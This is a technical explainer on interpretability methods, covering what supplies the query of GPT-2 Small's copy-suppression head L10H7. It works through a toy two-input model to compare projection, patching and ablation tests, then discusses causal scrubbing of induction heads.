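This shows that the unembedding direction influences L10H7's attention, but not that it supplies most of the score in a normal run. Adding t units of u to the query input raises the score by t(u·w), where w is the vector supplied by the key. The rate of increase, u·w, measures how sensitive the weights are to u. The QK calculation had already measured this sensitivity, so the new experiment largely confirmed on real text what the weights had implied.

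In the earlier toy example with two directions, adding one more unit of u would raise the score by 4, compared with only 1 for v. But v contributes 5 of the 9 points in the normal score, and projecting onto u alone would remove them.

Adding the part of L9H9's output perpendicular to the "Mary" direction also raised attention to "Mary". If the head read only the unembedding, this part should have had little effect.

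### What failed and what held

The projection experiments refute the claim that L10H7 selects tokens almost entirely by reading their unembedding directions. The head may still attend mainly to tokens the model predicts, since it could find them using another signal that correlates with the prediction.

The finding that L10H7 and L11H10 depend on the name movers also held. Replacing the name movers' output had cut the difference in attention to the two names to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. These results don't depend on which part of the output matters.

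A calculation from the weights agrees. The researchers combined a name mover's OV circuit with a later head's QK circuit, using effective embeddings for the names at both ends:

M = MLP₀(W_E)ᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

The table M shows how strongly the later head would match each name after the name mover had copied a particular one. Across the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the copied name had a median rank of 1 for L10H7 and L11H10, whether the name mover was L9H6 or L9H9. For the backup heads L10H2, L10H10 and L11H2, the median rank was between 136 and 141, so copying a name makes these heads attend to it less.

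This calculation uses the vector that a name mover would write, whereas the earlier QK calculation used a pure unembedding vector. It therefore supports the weaker but safer claim that L10H7 responds to the output of heads that copy a name. Part of that response depends on the name's unembedding direction, and part on something else in the same output.

### Did the projection just miss some copy suppression?

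McDougall and colleagues argue that the remaining failures are mostly copy suppression that their projection didn't capture, not a different function of the head. In 57 of the 6,000 completions they examined with the improved projection, the KL divergence from the normal model was still at least 0.1. In 39 of those, the normal head attended most to a capitalised word, a far higher proportion than in ordinary text. The researchers take this as a sign that the projection was still missing names and their variants.

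To show that capitalised words cause trouble for the projection, one would need to compare how often L10H7 attends most to them when the projection fails and when it works well, rather than using the rate in ordinary text. Repeated names are a typical target of copy suppression, so the head may often attend most to capitalised words even in the successful cases. The earlier finding about the simple projection is better evidence, because it comes from comparing the same head with and without the intervention.

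Even with the right comparison, failures on capitalised words wouldn't be conclusive evidence. The query might contain a general preference for names, which would make L10H7 attend to a name more than the model's prediction of that name warrants. This would produce the same failures, but no projection onto unembedding directions would fix them. Also, in 18 of the 57 cases, the main target wasn't a capitalised word.

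Other results support the researchers' argument more strongly. If L10H7 often had a large effect through tokens that the model wasn't strongly predicting, CSPA's attention restriction should have done more damage than it did. In the paired keep-only and removal tests, the head also attended to few tokens without any contribution from the unembedding direction.

Both results make an entirely separate function unlikely where the head matters most, but they are compatible with a preference for names. A name that has already appeared can easily be among the 5% of context tokens that the model predicts most strongly, so the restriction would keep it. The head could then attend to it more than to other strongly predicted tokens for a reason the restriction doesn't test.

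How much of L10H7's behavior could serve other functions also depends on the metric. CSPA recovered 76.9% of the head's effect by KL divergence, but only 45% when the researchers measured the absolute change in loss at each completion. That second figure rose to 73.3% among the completions where the loss changed most, so the description fits worst where the head has small effects. In the appendix on query projections, the researchers write that the 61% "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions". This seems to conflict with their explanation of the failures a few sentences later. There is good evidence that L10H7 mostly suppresses predicted tokens, but why it attends to one predicted token more than another is still partly unexplained.

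### Has anyone identified the rest of the query?

McDougall and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were "not sure what this perpendicular component represents", and they kept the sentence in the 2024 version. They also extended their survey to Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and found weaker copy suppression heads there, but had no mechanistic account of them.

Later studies describe what L10H7 writes. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It found features that suppress tokens in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, with L10H7 as the top contributor. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses a weight-based method to classify L10H7 and L11H10 as heads that suppress names. These results agree with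 the original account of the OV circuit but do not settle what the query does.

Other researchers have developed tools that could be applied to the query, but have used them on different heads. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) splits a head's QK matrix into 64 terms, each of which multiplies the amount of one direction in the query input by the amount of one direction in the key input. For a given pair of tokens, 20 or fewer terms usually accounted for the score, and often two or three were enough. The method suits this problem well because it doesn't assume that the relevant directions are unembeddings. But Franco and Crovella started from the three name movers, which don't include L10H7, and traced their inputs backwards.

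To test the signals they found, they also removed them from the residual stream. This usually made the model worse at choosing the right name, even though the edited vector generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original. A missing part of L10H7's query could therefore be very small compared with the whole residual stream and still have a noticeable effect.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives one clue about what such a signal might contain. In the sentences about two people, the name movers' queries seem to carry only information about position, and these heads appear to find the right name by matching where the names occurred. L10H7 attends from the same final position, so it may have access to similar information. But it can't rely on that information alone to tell the names apart, because replacing the name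 movers' output almost removed its preference for "Mary".

Work on other models suggests that the hypothesis of a single query direction was always ambitious. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacement attention layers made of thousands of small heads, each writing along only one direction. One small head in their Pythia-160M replacement performs copy suppression. But the replacement became markedly less accurate when they reduced the number of query and key dimensions, so they kept all 64. They suggest that even simple attention behaviours may need several dimensions to determine where to attend. Lee and colleagues also look for subspaces of several dimensions, and have used their method on larger language models to find semantic categories and features that bind pieces of information together.

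Dahiya and Blondin moved the trained weights of Pythia's suppressing heads into early checkpoints of the same models. This closed between 35% and 68% of the performance gap between the early checkpoints and the finished models. They transplanted the query, key, value and output weights together, so the result shows that the heads' learned weights matter but doesn't identify what the query weights respond to.

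The closest result concerns L11H10. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into components that each read one direction and write another. When L11H10 attends from "to" back to "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John, the strongest match pairs query components active on prepositions and verbs with a key component active on names. Deleting these components shifted the head's attention. Cao and colleagues traced the query components back to L8H6, a head that helps the model avoid the repeated name.

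None of these components is specific to "Mary", and the result seems to conflict with the 0.0006 that McDougall and colleagues found for the same head. If L8H6 feeds L11H10's query directly, it is unclear why changing only the name movers' output removes the preference for "Mary". Perhaps the match between prepositions and names raises the scores of both names, while the name movers determine which gets more attention. Cao and colleagues analysed a single sentence, so this is only a conjecture.

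A similar signal in L10H7 would fit the failures on capitalised words. Part of the head's query would mean roughly "a name is likely here", and projecting the query onto the unembedding directions of particular tokens would remove much of that part. But Cao and colleagues didn't analyse L10H7, and no published study appears to have identified the perpendicular component of its query.

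## Which experiments can tell a true input from one that merely accompanies it?

Several experiments on L10H7's query agreed with the hypothesis that the projection later refuted. The researchers ran them properly, but most would have given much the same result whether the hypothesis was true or false. A made-up head, simple enough to work out by hand, shows why.

### A head with two possible inputs

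Let u and p be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and suppose that everything relevant in the head's query input has the form

x = a·u + b·p

An upstream head always writes both parts in equal amounts. It might write a = b = 1 on one text and a = b = 3 on another. On the text we'll use, a = b = 2. For L10H7, u would be the unembedding direction of "Mary", and p would be the perpendicular part of what a name mover writes.

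Here are two hypotheses about the head's attention score for some earlier token:

- Hypothesis A: score = 5a. The head reads u and ignores p.
- Hypothesis B: score = a + 4b. The head responds slightly to u and mostly reads p.

Both give a score of 10 on our text.

| Experiment | Values of a and b | Result under A | Result under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 2, 2 | score 10 | score 10 |
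| Correlate a with the score | equal on every text | correlation 1 | correlation 1 |
| Use one unit of pure u as the input | 1, 0 | score 5 | score 1 |
| Add one unit of u | 3, 2 | score 15 | score 11 |
| Keep only u | 2, 0 | score 10 | score 2 |
| Remove u | 0, 2 | score 0 | score 8 |

Suppose a researcher believes A and checks only whether each result has the predicted sign. The amount of u correlates perfectly with the score, a pure u input gives a positive score, and adding u raises the score. B also predicts all three results, so their signs cannot distinguish A from B. The sizes of the projection results can, because keeping only u preserves the whole score under A but a fifth of it under B, and removing u destroys those same fractions.

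The researcher can use the pure input and the added unit to choose between A and B, but only by looking at the size of the effect. Each unit of u adds 5 points under A and 1 point under B. The text contains 2 units, so u supplies all 10 points under A and 2 of the 10 under B.

The evidence on L10H7 did not include this last step. The weight calculation gave only the *rank* of the matching token, and a head like B can rank every token first for its own unembedding direction while getting most of its actual score from elsewhere. Adding more of the direction raised attention, but it would have done so whether or not the head normally gets most of its score from that direction.

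### Why more text doesn't help

Subtracting one hypothesis from the other gives

5a − (a + 4b) = 4(a − b)

This is zero whenever a = b, so a million texts on which the upstream head writes equal amounts would distinguish A from B no better than one such text.

The upstream head is a *confounder*, a common cause of both the quantity that the researcher measures and the quantity that may be driving the score. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a correlation fits a causal link and a confounder equally well. They call a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish an *equivalence class*. In their example, one of two iron filings is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, A and B are equivalent for anyone who only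 watches the model run.

Real components are rarely as strict as the one in the example. If the upstream head occasionally wrote a = 3 and b = 1, A would predict a score of 15 and B a score of 7, so one such text could show which hypothesis is right without any intervention. These texts are worth searching for, but they may be rare. Other inputs also affect a real head's score, so noise can easily hide a small gap between a and b.

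Researchers can also write texts that separate two candidate inputs. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, a head might find the right name by its identity or by its position. Heimersheim and Nanda list changes to such sentences that affect only one of these properties. Replacing the names while keeping the grammar changes the identities, and swapping their order changes the positions. This method works when the candidate inputs correspond to something a writer can vary. Nobody knows what the perpendicular part of a name mover's output represents, so nobody knows how to write a sentence that changes only that part.

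### How much a result is worth

How far a result should shift a researcher between two hypotheses depends on how likely each of them made it:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if A) / P(result if B)

Suppose the researcher starts with even odds. A correlation between a and the score has a probability of, say, 0.99 under either hypothesis, so finding one leaves the odds even, and so would ten more tests of the same kind. The researcher then keeps only u and counts the test as passed if at least 80% of the score survives. Allowing for noise, A might pass with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.05, so a pass moves the odds to 18 to 1 for A. A failure has probability 0.1 under A and 0.95 under B, so it moves the odds to almost 10 to 1 for B.

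How strongly a test supports a hypothesis depends on the rival it is compared with. If the alternative to A were that the head attends at random, the correlation would be excellent evidence for A. The weight calculation for L10H7 refuted the rival hypothesis that the head simply matches identical tokens, but it was weak evidence against a rival in which the query responds both to the unembedding and to something written alongside it.

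Millière and Buckner ask whether probing and attention maps are strong enough to disconfirm false hypotheses. These methods can disconfirm a hypothesis that predicts the wrong correlations, but not one that predicts the right correlations and is wrong about the cause.

### "Influences", "is needed" and "is enough"

The statement that a head reads u can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different experiment.

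- *u influences the score*: changing the amount of u, with everything else in place, changes the score. Adding a unit of u tests this. It is true under both A and B.
- *u is needed*: without u, the score collapses. The removal projection tests this. It is true under A. Under B the head loses only 2 points of 10.
- *u is enough*: u by itself produces roughly the normal score. The keep-only projection tests this. It is true under A and false under B.

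The hypothesis about L10H7's query was that the unembedding direction is enough, but adding more of that direction showed only that it has an influence.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

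*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a component as *necessary* for a behaviour if removing the component eliminates the behaviour, and as *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. But to test sufficiency, the review recommends copying the component's activation from a normal run into a run on an altered text. The rest of the model is still active in that second run and supplies everything the two texts have in common. The test therefore shows that the component is enough to restore the *difference* between the texts, which is weaker than the definition requires.

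*Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, comes closer to the definition. The study set all but a chosen few components to zero and checked whether those few could still produce the behaviour. This is the whole-component counterpart of a keep-only projection.

### From scores to attention

The softmax complicates all three claims, because a head's output depends on attention weights and not directly on scores. Suppose the head can attend to only one other token, whose score stays at 8. With a score of 10, our token gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁸), or 0.88 of the attention. If our token's score falls to 2, it gets about 0.002.

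| Experiment | Attention under A | Attention under B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Add one unit of u | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Keep only u | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| Remove u | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

Adding u now separates the hypotheses less well than before. The scores were 15 and 11, but attention can't rise above 1, so both results look like a head attending almost entirely to one token. Keeping only u separates them better, because under B the score falls by a factor of 5 while attention falls by a factor of more than 300.

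Removing u takes away only a fifth of the score under B, yet attention drops from 0.88 to 0.50. Someone who saw only the attention could conclude that u was the main input. It therefore helps to record scores as well as attention weights, including the scores of competing tokens, since editing a query usually changes all of them. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their method, which explains the score at each position but doesn't automatically show why the head didn't attend somewhere else.

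The competing token can even determine whether an input is needed or enough, with the head's weights unchanged. Suppose a third head's score is 5a + 5b, which is 20 on our text and 10 after either projection. If the competitor scores 8, the head gives our token 0.88 of its attention after either projection, so u is enough but not needed. If the competitor scores 15, attention falls from 0.99 to 0.007 after either projection, so u is needed but not enough.

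Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two arrangements as OR gates and AND gates and match each to a direction of activation patching. *Denoising* copies an activation from a normal run into a run on an altered text, to see whether it restores the behaviour. *Noising* copies in the opposite direction, to see whether it breaks the behaviour. If a component needs both inputs (an AND gate), noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either input is enough (an OR gate), denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss inputs that the model uses.

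The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that claims about what is necessary or sufficient hold only for the interventions and contexts that researchers have tested.

### Finding the upstream component first

To use a projection, researchers must choose a direction in the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. They usually narrow the search by finding which earlier components supply the input. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single heads and MLPs, and finally testing the connections between them.

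Ordinary activation patching can't isolate a connection between two components. If an experimenter replaces the output of the name mover L9H9, every later component receives the replacement, and L10H7's attention may change because the layer 9 MLP, which comes between the two heads, responded to it. *Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of the sentences about Mary and John, changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest alone. It can therefore test whether L9H9 feeds L10H7's query directly.

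1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on a sentence with other names and save the output of L9H9.
3. Take the residual stream that L10H7 received in the original run, subtract L9H9's original output, and add its output from the other sentence.
4. Compute L10H7's query from this edited copy. Keep the original keys and values, and recompute the attention.

Step 3 is possible because the residual stream is a sum. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a network. They use the example of two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream. Writing the input separately each time it is used gives

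output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In a normal run, all four copies of x are the same. To test whether f₁ depends on what f₀ wrote, the experimenter replaces x₃ with a different input and keeps the other three. If the output stays the same, that path doesn't matter on those inputs. A hypothesis is then a list of paths that matter, and the experimenter tests it by feeding a different input to every path not on the list.

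Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical when one patches whole components. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the first arrangement has a component A that affects the output only through a component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the result. Only the second arrangement has a direct path from A to the output.

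Even the coarse search depends on choices that seem minor. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the search for important heads in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They altered the repeated name either by adding random noise to its embedding or by replacing it with the other name in the sentence, and the two methods picked out different sets of heads. With replacement, patching found both heads that suppress names when they measured the difference between two logits, but only one when they measured the probability of the right answer. It found at most one of the three name movers with either measure. They conclude that finding the full set would have required path patching and extensive manual inspection.

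Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind causal claims from patching: the patched components account for every causal path, patching doesn't activate normally dormant paths, and the metric reflects the property of interest. Zhang and Nanda's results show how easily the first and third can fail.

Patching can also remove the entire effect without showing which direction is the true input. In the toy example, replacing the upstream head's output with its output on a text where a = b = 0 lowers the score from 10 to 0 under both hypotheses, because it removes both u and p. Replacing the name movers' output had the same limitation for L10H7.

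### Stating the claim and a rival

A testable claim names the head, the input (query, key or value), the direction, and whether that direction is influential, necessary or sufficient. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, provide an example involving the key input. They asked language models multiple-choice questions, some preceded by a persuasive passage in favour of a wrong answer. They found that a few heads copied whichever answer option they attended to, and that the passage moved these heads' attention from the right option to the wrong one.

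For the main such head in Llama-3, restoring only the attention weights from the run without persuasion raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points on average. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47. So most of the effect came from where the head attended, and the researchers looked for a single direction in the keys that controlled this. They approximated the score for each option as

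score ≈ (amount of u_q in the query) × (a constant) × (amount of u_k in the key)

The query is the same for every option, so the option whose key contains the most u_k should receive the most attention.

The rival hypothesis should be the most plausible one under which the claim is false but all the existing evidence still holds. Once patching has identified the upstream component, the obvious rival is that the true input is something else that component writes. Before running the experiment, it helps to write down the number each hypothesis predicts. If the predictions are close, even a clean result will do little to distinguish the hypotheses.

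### Editing one input of one head

The edit should change only the input that the claim is about. The experimenter therefore copies the residual stream, deletes u from the copy, and uses the copy to compute one head's query. Deleting u from the stream itself would also change the head's keys and values at that position and the input of every later component. Sun and colleagues limited their edit in a similar way, changing the keys only in their selected heads and only for attention from the final position.

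Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and breaks off after a second "Aunt". They scaled down the features for names of aunts and uncles on the "Sally" token, but only where those features entered the keys of a selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". When the researchers also froze the attention of all the other heads, editing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suggest that later heads normally compensate when an earlier one stops attending.

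Testing a claim about what one head reads requires freezing the other heads, because this gives a better estimate of what the edited heads do themselves. Leaving the other heads free shows how the edit would affect the model as a whole.

### Choosing what goes in the gap

Removing something from a vector always means replacing it with another value, even if that value is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary choice, since nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. Researchers can instead use the average, a value from another text, or *optimal ablation*, which substitutes the constant that raises the model's loss least.

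*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the choice of replacement. Kshirsagar trained a chess model to do part of its reasoning in vectors that it feeds back to itself instead of in words. Replacing those vectors with one fixed vector, or with random noise of similar size, did not change how often the model played legal moves. Removing them did slight harm. Setting them to exactly zero cut legal moves from 48% to 1% before reinforcement learning, and from 61% to 9% after it. An experimenter who tried only zeros would have concluded that the model depended on the vectors' content, but the other replacements suggest that the model performs badly when given vectors of zeros.

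Setting the projection b to zero tests whether p contributes at all, whereas setting it to its dataset average tests whether p explains how a text differs from a typical one. Suppose that b averages 2 over the dataset, and take a text on which the upstream head writes a = b = 4, so that both hypotheses give a score of 20. If we keep u and set b to zero, the score under B falls to 4. If we set b to its average, the score falls only to 12. On a text where b is already 2, replacing it with the average changes nothing, so the test would pass under both hypotheses.

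### Freezing or recomputing LayerNorm

In the toy example, x has length √(2² + 2²) = 2.83. Keeping only u reduces the length to 2. If LayerNorm then rescales the vector to its former length, the amount of u rises from 2 to 2.83, and the scores become 14.1 under A and 2.8 under B, instead of 10 and 2.

Recomputing the divisor can also reverse the result of the removal projection. Under B, removing u with the divisor frozen lowers the score from 10 to 8. With the divisor recomputed, the remaining p grows to 2.83 units and the score rises to 11.3. The head responds positively to u, but deleting u makes it attend more because LayerNorm amplifies whatever is left.

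In a real residual stream, one direction usually accounts for a small part of the vector's length, so removing it barely changes LayerNorm's divisor, while keeping only that direction makes the divisor much smaller. Freezing the divisor at its original value is the better default for measuring how much a direction contributes to the normal score. Recomputing the divisor shows how the head would respond if it received the edited vector. If the two versions disagree, the result partly reflects the rescaling.

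### Comparing with other directions and other heads

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method for testing whether a model uses a property: remove the property from the model's internal vectors and check whether its predictions get worse. The paper used iterative nullspace projection to remove the property. Because any edit may do damage, a drop in performance is weak evidence without a comparison.

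Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated some of those experiments on the language model BERT, which normally predicted 94.1% of words correctly. Removing information about grammatical dependencies took 779 projections and cut accuracy to 8.7%, but 779 projections along random directions cut it to 4.7%. The first drop alone therefore doesn't show that BERT uses the information. Random removal also lowered accuracy more for one of the two other properties they tested.

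More precise methods passed the same control. Mean projection removes one direction per grammatical class, computed from that class's average vector, for a total of only 41. Removing these directions lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. So BERT probably does use the information, but the original method couldn't have shown it.

When an experiment tests a single direction, a random direction is often too weak a control. In 768 dimensions, our vector of length 2.83 would typically have a component of about 0.1 along a random direction, compared with 2 along u. Removing the random direction would therefore change almost nothing, and keeping only it would preserve almost nothing. A fairer control is a direction that is just as prominent in the vector but has no role in the hypothesis, such as the unembedding direction of another strongly predicted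 token.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a control of this sort. The researchers deleted features that they expected to attract attention from later tokens. For comparison, they also deleted other features of equal length that were active on the same text. Deleting a chosen feature typically changed the attention by around 0.001, while deleting most of the comparison features changed it by around 0.00001. Without the comparison, an effect of 0.001 would seem negligible.

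Running the same test on other heads can show whether almost any head would pass it. In the ablation designed for copy suppression, for example, many unrelated heads scored above 50%. Researchers can also try a method on heads whose inputs they already know. Lee and colleagues trained single heads on a retrieval task built from known variables, and checked that their method recovered those variables before applying it to a language model.

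A direction can seem to be a head's input only because it overlaps with the real one. Suppose a head reads only a direction v, and the residual stream contains only v. If a researcher tests a direction u whose cosine similarity with v is 0.6, keeping only the component along u preserves 0.6², or 36%, of the score. A head that reads u and several other things could produce the same result. Testing u and v against each other would distinguish the two cases, but the researcher has to think of v first.

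### Varying the strength

A single edit shows the effect of an input at only one strength. In the toy example, raising a from 0 to its normal value of 2 while b stays at 2 moves the score from 0 to 10 under A, but only from 8 to 10 under B. Strengths between zero and normal are the informative ones for testing a claim about how the head usually works. A direction that changes attention only at ten times its normal strength may have little to do with the head's ordinary behaviour.

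Sun and colleagues removed the component along u_k from the keys, then added it back to one answer option at various strengths, measured in standard deviations of its normal variation. The more they added, the more often the model chose that option. Adding random perpendicular vectors had a negligible effect, and so did adding the direction to the values instead of the keys. These controls show that the effect depends on this direction entering through the keys. But the rest of each key stayed in place, and the researchers chose how much to add. So the experiment shows that u_k can control the head's attention, but not that it supplies most of the score on unmodified prompts.

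Joshi and colleagues make the same point about *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Successful steering shows that researchers can control the behaviour through that direction, but it takes further evidence to show that the model itself uses the direction as a variable.

Comparing the strength of edits across methods requires a common unit. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, edited logit-lens directions, probe directions and learned features in four language models. The multiplier that sets an edit's strength meant something different in each method, so they compared edits by how far each one moved the activation, relative to the activation's size. By that measure, adding one unit of u to our vector, which has length 2.83, is a large edit of 1/2.83, or 35%.

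### Scoring the result on natural text

The last step is to measure how much of the head's effect remains on ordinary text not used to find the direction. A direction or correction fitted to a set of examples will usually look better on those examples than on new ones. Ideally, the model should also not have seen this text in training, since it may handle memorised passages differently. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the hypothesis, because a component that does one thing on a narrow set of inputs may do something else on others.

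They score a hypothesis by its *proportion explained*. This has the same form as the effect recovered, but the numerator is the average change when only the unimportant paths are altered, and the denominator is the average change when all paths are altered. If altering all paths badly damages the model's performance, the denominator is large and a poor hypothesis can score close to 100%. For example, if the denominator is 10, an explanation that is off by 0.5 on average still scores 95%. The score can also mislead if the experimenter averages the loss before comparing it with the normal loss. An explanation that raises the loss by 0.1 on half of the texts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half then appears perfect.

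The choice of what to measure on each text also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda generally favour the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers because components add to it directly, whereas adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But a patch that merely damages the model can also improve the logit difference by making a confident wrong answer less likely. They recommend calculating several metrics, since each takes little computation once the model has run.

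Finally, an average can hide texts on which the explanation fails badly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest examining those texts separately, because the model may be using a different mechanism on them. For example, if a keep-only projection recovers 90% of a head's effect overall but almost none on texts with repeated surnames, the head may have a second input related to the surnames.

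## Did the standard account of induction heads survive a causal test?

As with L10H7, researchers described the inputs of *induction heads* too simply. These are the best-known attention heads in language models, and they continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the logit for B. Researchers write this as [A][B] … [A] → [B].

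Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models and explained them with a circuit of two heads, which became the standard account. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested this account in its 2022 report *Causal Scrubbing*. When the researchers left only the account's proposed inputs intact, 35% of the heads' effect remained.

### Three inputs, three claims

Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs". The tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the current token A is the second "urs", and the right continuation B is "ley". According to the standard account:

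1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every token to the one before it. At the first "ley", it writes that the preceding token was "urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second "urs" comes from that token's embedding, and its key at the first "ley" comes from the previous-token head's output. The two match, so the head attends to "ley".
3. The head's value at "ley" comes from the embedding of "ley", so the head raises the logit for "ley".

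If e_A is the embedding of A, the claims about the query and key together say that

score ≈ e_A W_QK (W_OV e_A)

where W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. The previous-token head is essential because the embedding of "ley" contains nothing about the token before it. This is why induction heads appear only in models with at least two layers of attention.

### Why the account was persuasive

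Elhage and colleagues displayed the induction heads' attention patterns on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where the Dursleys' and Potters' names recur. The heads repeatedly attended to earlier occurrences of the token that was about to come next. Elhage and colleagues then gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, although random tokens have none of the regularities of ordinary text.

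In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token after the earlier copy of the current token and raises that token's logit. They defined the heads by behaviour because the weights of large models with MLPs are much harder to analyse. A head can therefore meet the definition regardless of what supplies its query and key.

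Elhage and colleagues also had weight-based evidence. They measured how strongly each first-layer head feeds the keys of each second-layer head by computing

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the model they studied, only one first-layer head, the previous-token head, seemed to feed the induction heads at all.

This result came partly from a software bug. To save computation, the researchers' code rearranged the matrices in the product. Rearranging them can change the product's norm, and AB can be zero when BA isn't, although the sum of the diagonal entries is the same for both. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, explained in a later correction that the faulty calculation responded very strongly to the combination an induction head should have with a previous-token head, and filtered out other kinds. The corrected calculation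 showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The bug hid the extra inputs that would have counted against the account, so the calculation was a poor test of it. Even so, Elhage and colleagues had stated the general claim carefully, calling the two-head circuit the "minimal way to create an induction head" and writing that induction heads can be more complicated.

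### How causal scrubbing works

*Causal scrubbing* turns a hypothesis into a list of changes that should make no difference, then makes them all at once.

1. Draw the model's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and arrows showing which components feed which.
2. Draw the hypothesis as a second, simpler graph, and match each of its nodes to a node of the model.
3. Run the model on a text. Working back from the output, replace each activation with one from another text wherever the hypothesis permits it.
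4. Repeat over many texts and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

If an input is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its replacement can come from any text. If a component represents some property under the hypothesis, the replacement for its activation must come from a text with the same property. Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second, and the third doesn't matter. In a run on (5, 6, 7), A's activation can be replaced with its activation from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. B's activation can't be, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't.

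Causal scrubbing uses resample ablation to test whether a component carries information that matters for the behaviour. A model might depend on getting *some* normal input from a component without using anything specific to the current text.

For the induction heads, the score was

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_scrubbed) / (L_ablated − L_normal)

where L is the average loss, and L_ablated is its value when the induction heads receive a different text altogether. The score has the same form as the effect recovered for L10H7, with loss in place of KL divergence.

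### The first test

The researchers used a model with two layers of attention, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They used attention patterns to identify L1H5 and L1H6 as induction heads and L0H0 as the previous-token head. They tested the model on OpenWebText, but only after tokens where induction tends to help.

The average loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the two induction heads received their inputs from another text, so the standard account had to explain an increase of 0.053.

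To test the claim about the query, the researchers kept the current token's embedding but replaced everything the first-layer heads had added to the query with their output on another text. This recovered 51% of the difference. The corresponding test of the value recovered 90%.

The test of the key was stricter. It kept only what L0H0 had copied from the previous position and took L0H0's attention weights from another text, so the key depended on a head that attended in the same general way whatever the sentence. This recovered 79%.

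With all three restrictions in place, the score was 35% (a loss of about 0.194). The separate scores help explain this low result, since their product, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, is 0.36. The scores need not multiply like this, but in all six versions of the hypothesis the researchers tested, the combined score was within 1.5 percentage points of the product. So a low combined score can come from several moderate errors. If the pattern held, three claims that each recovered 90% would together recover about 73%.

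### What the refinements added

The researchers then allowed more information through, one step at a time.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average attention of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
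| 4. Restrict those heads again, more carefully | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

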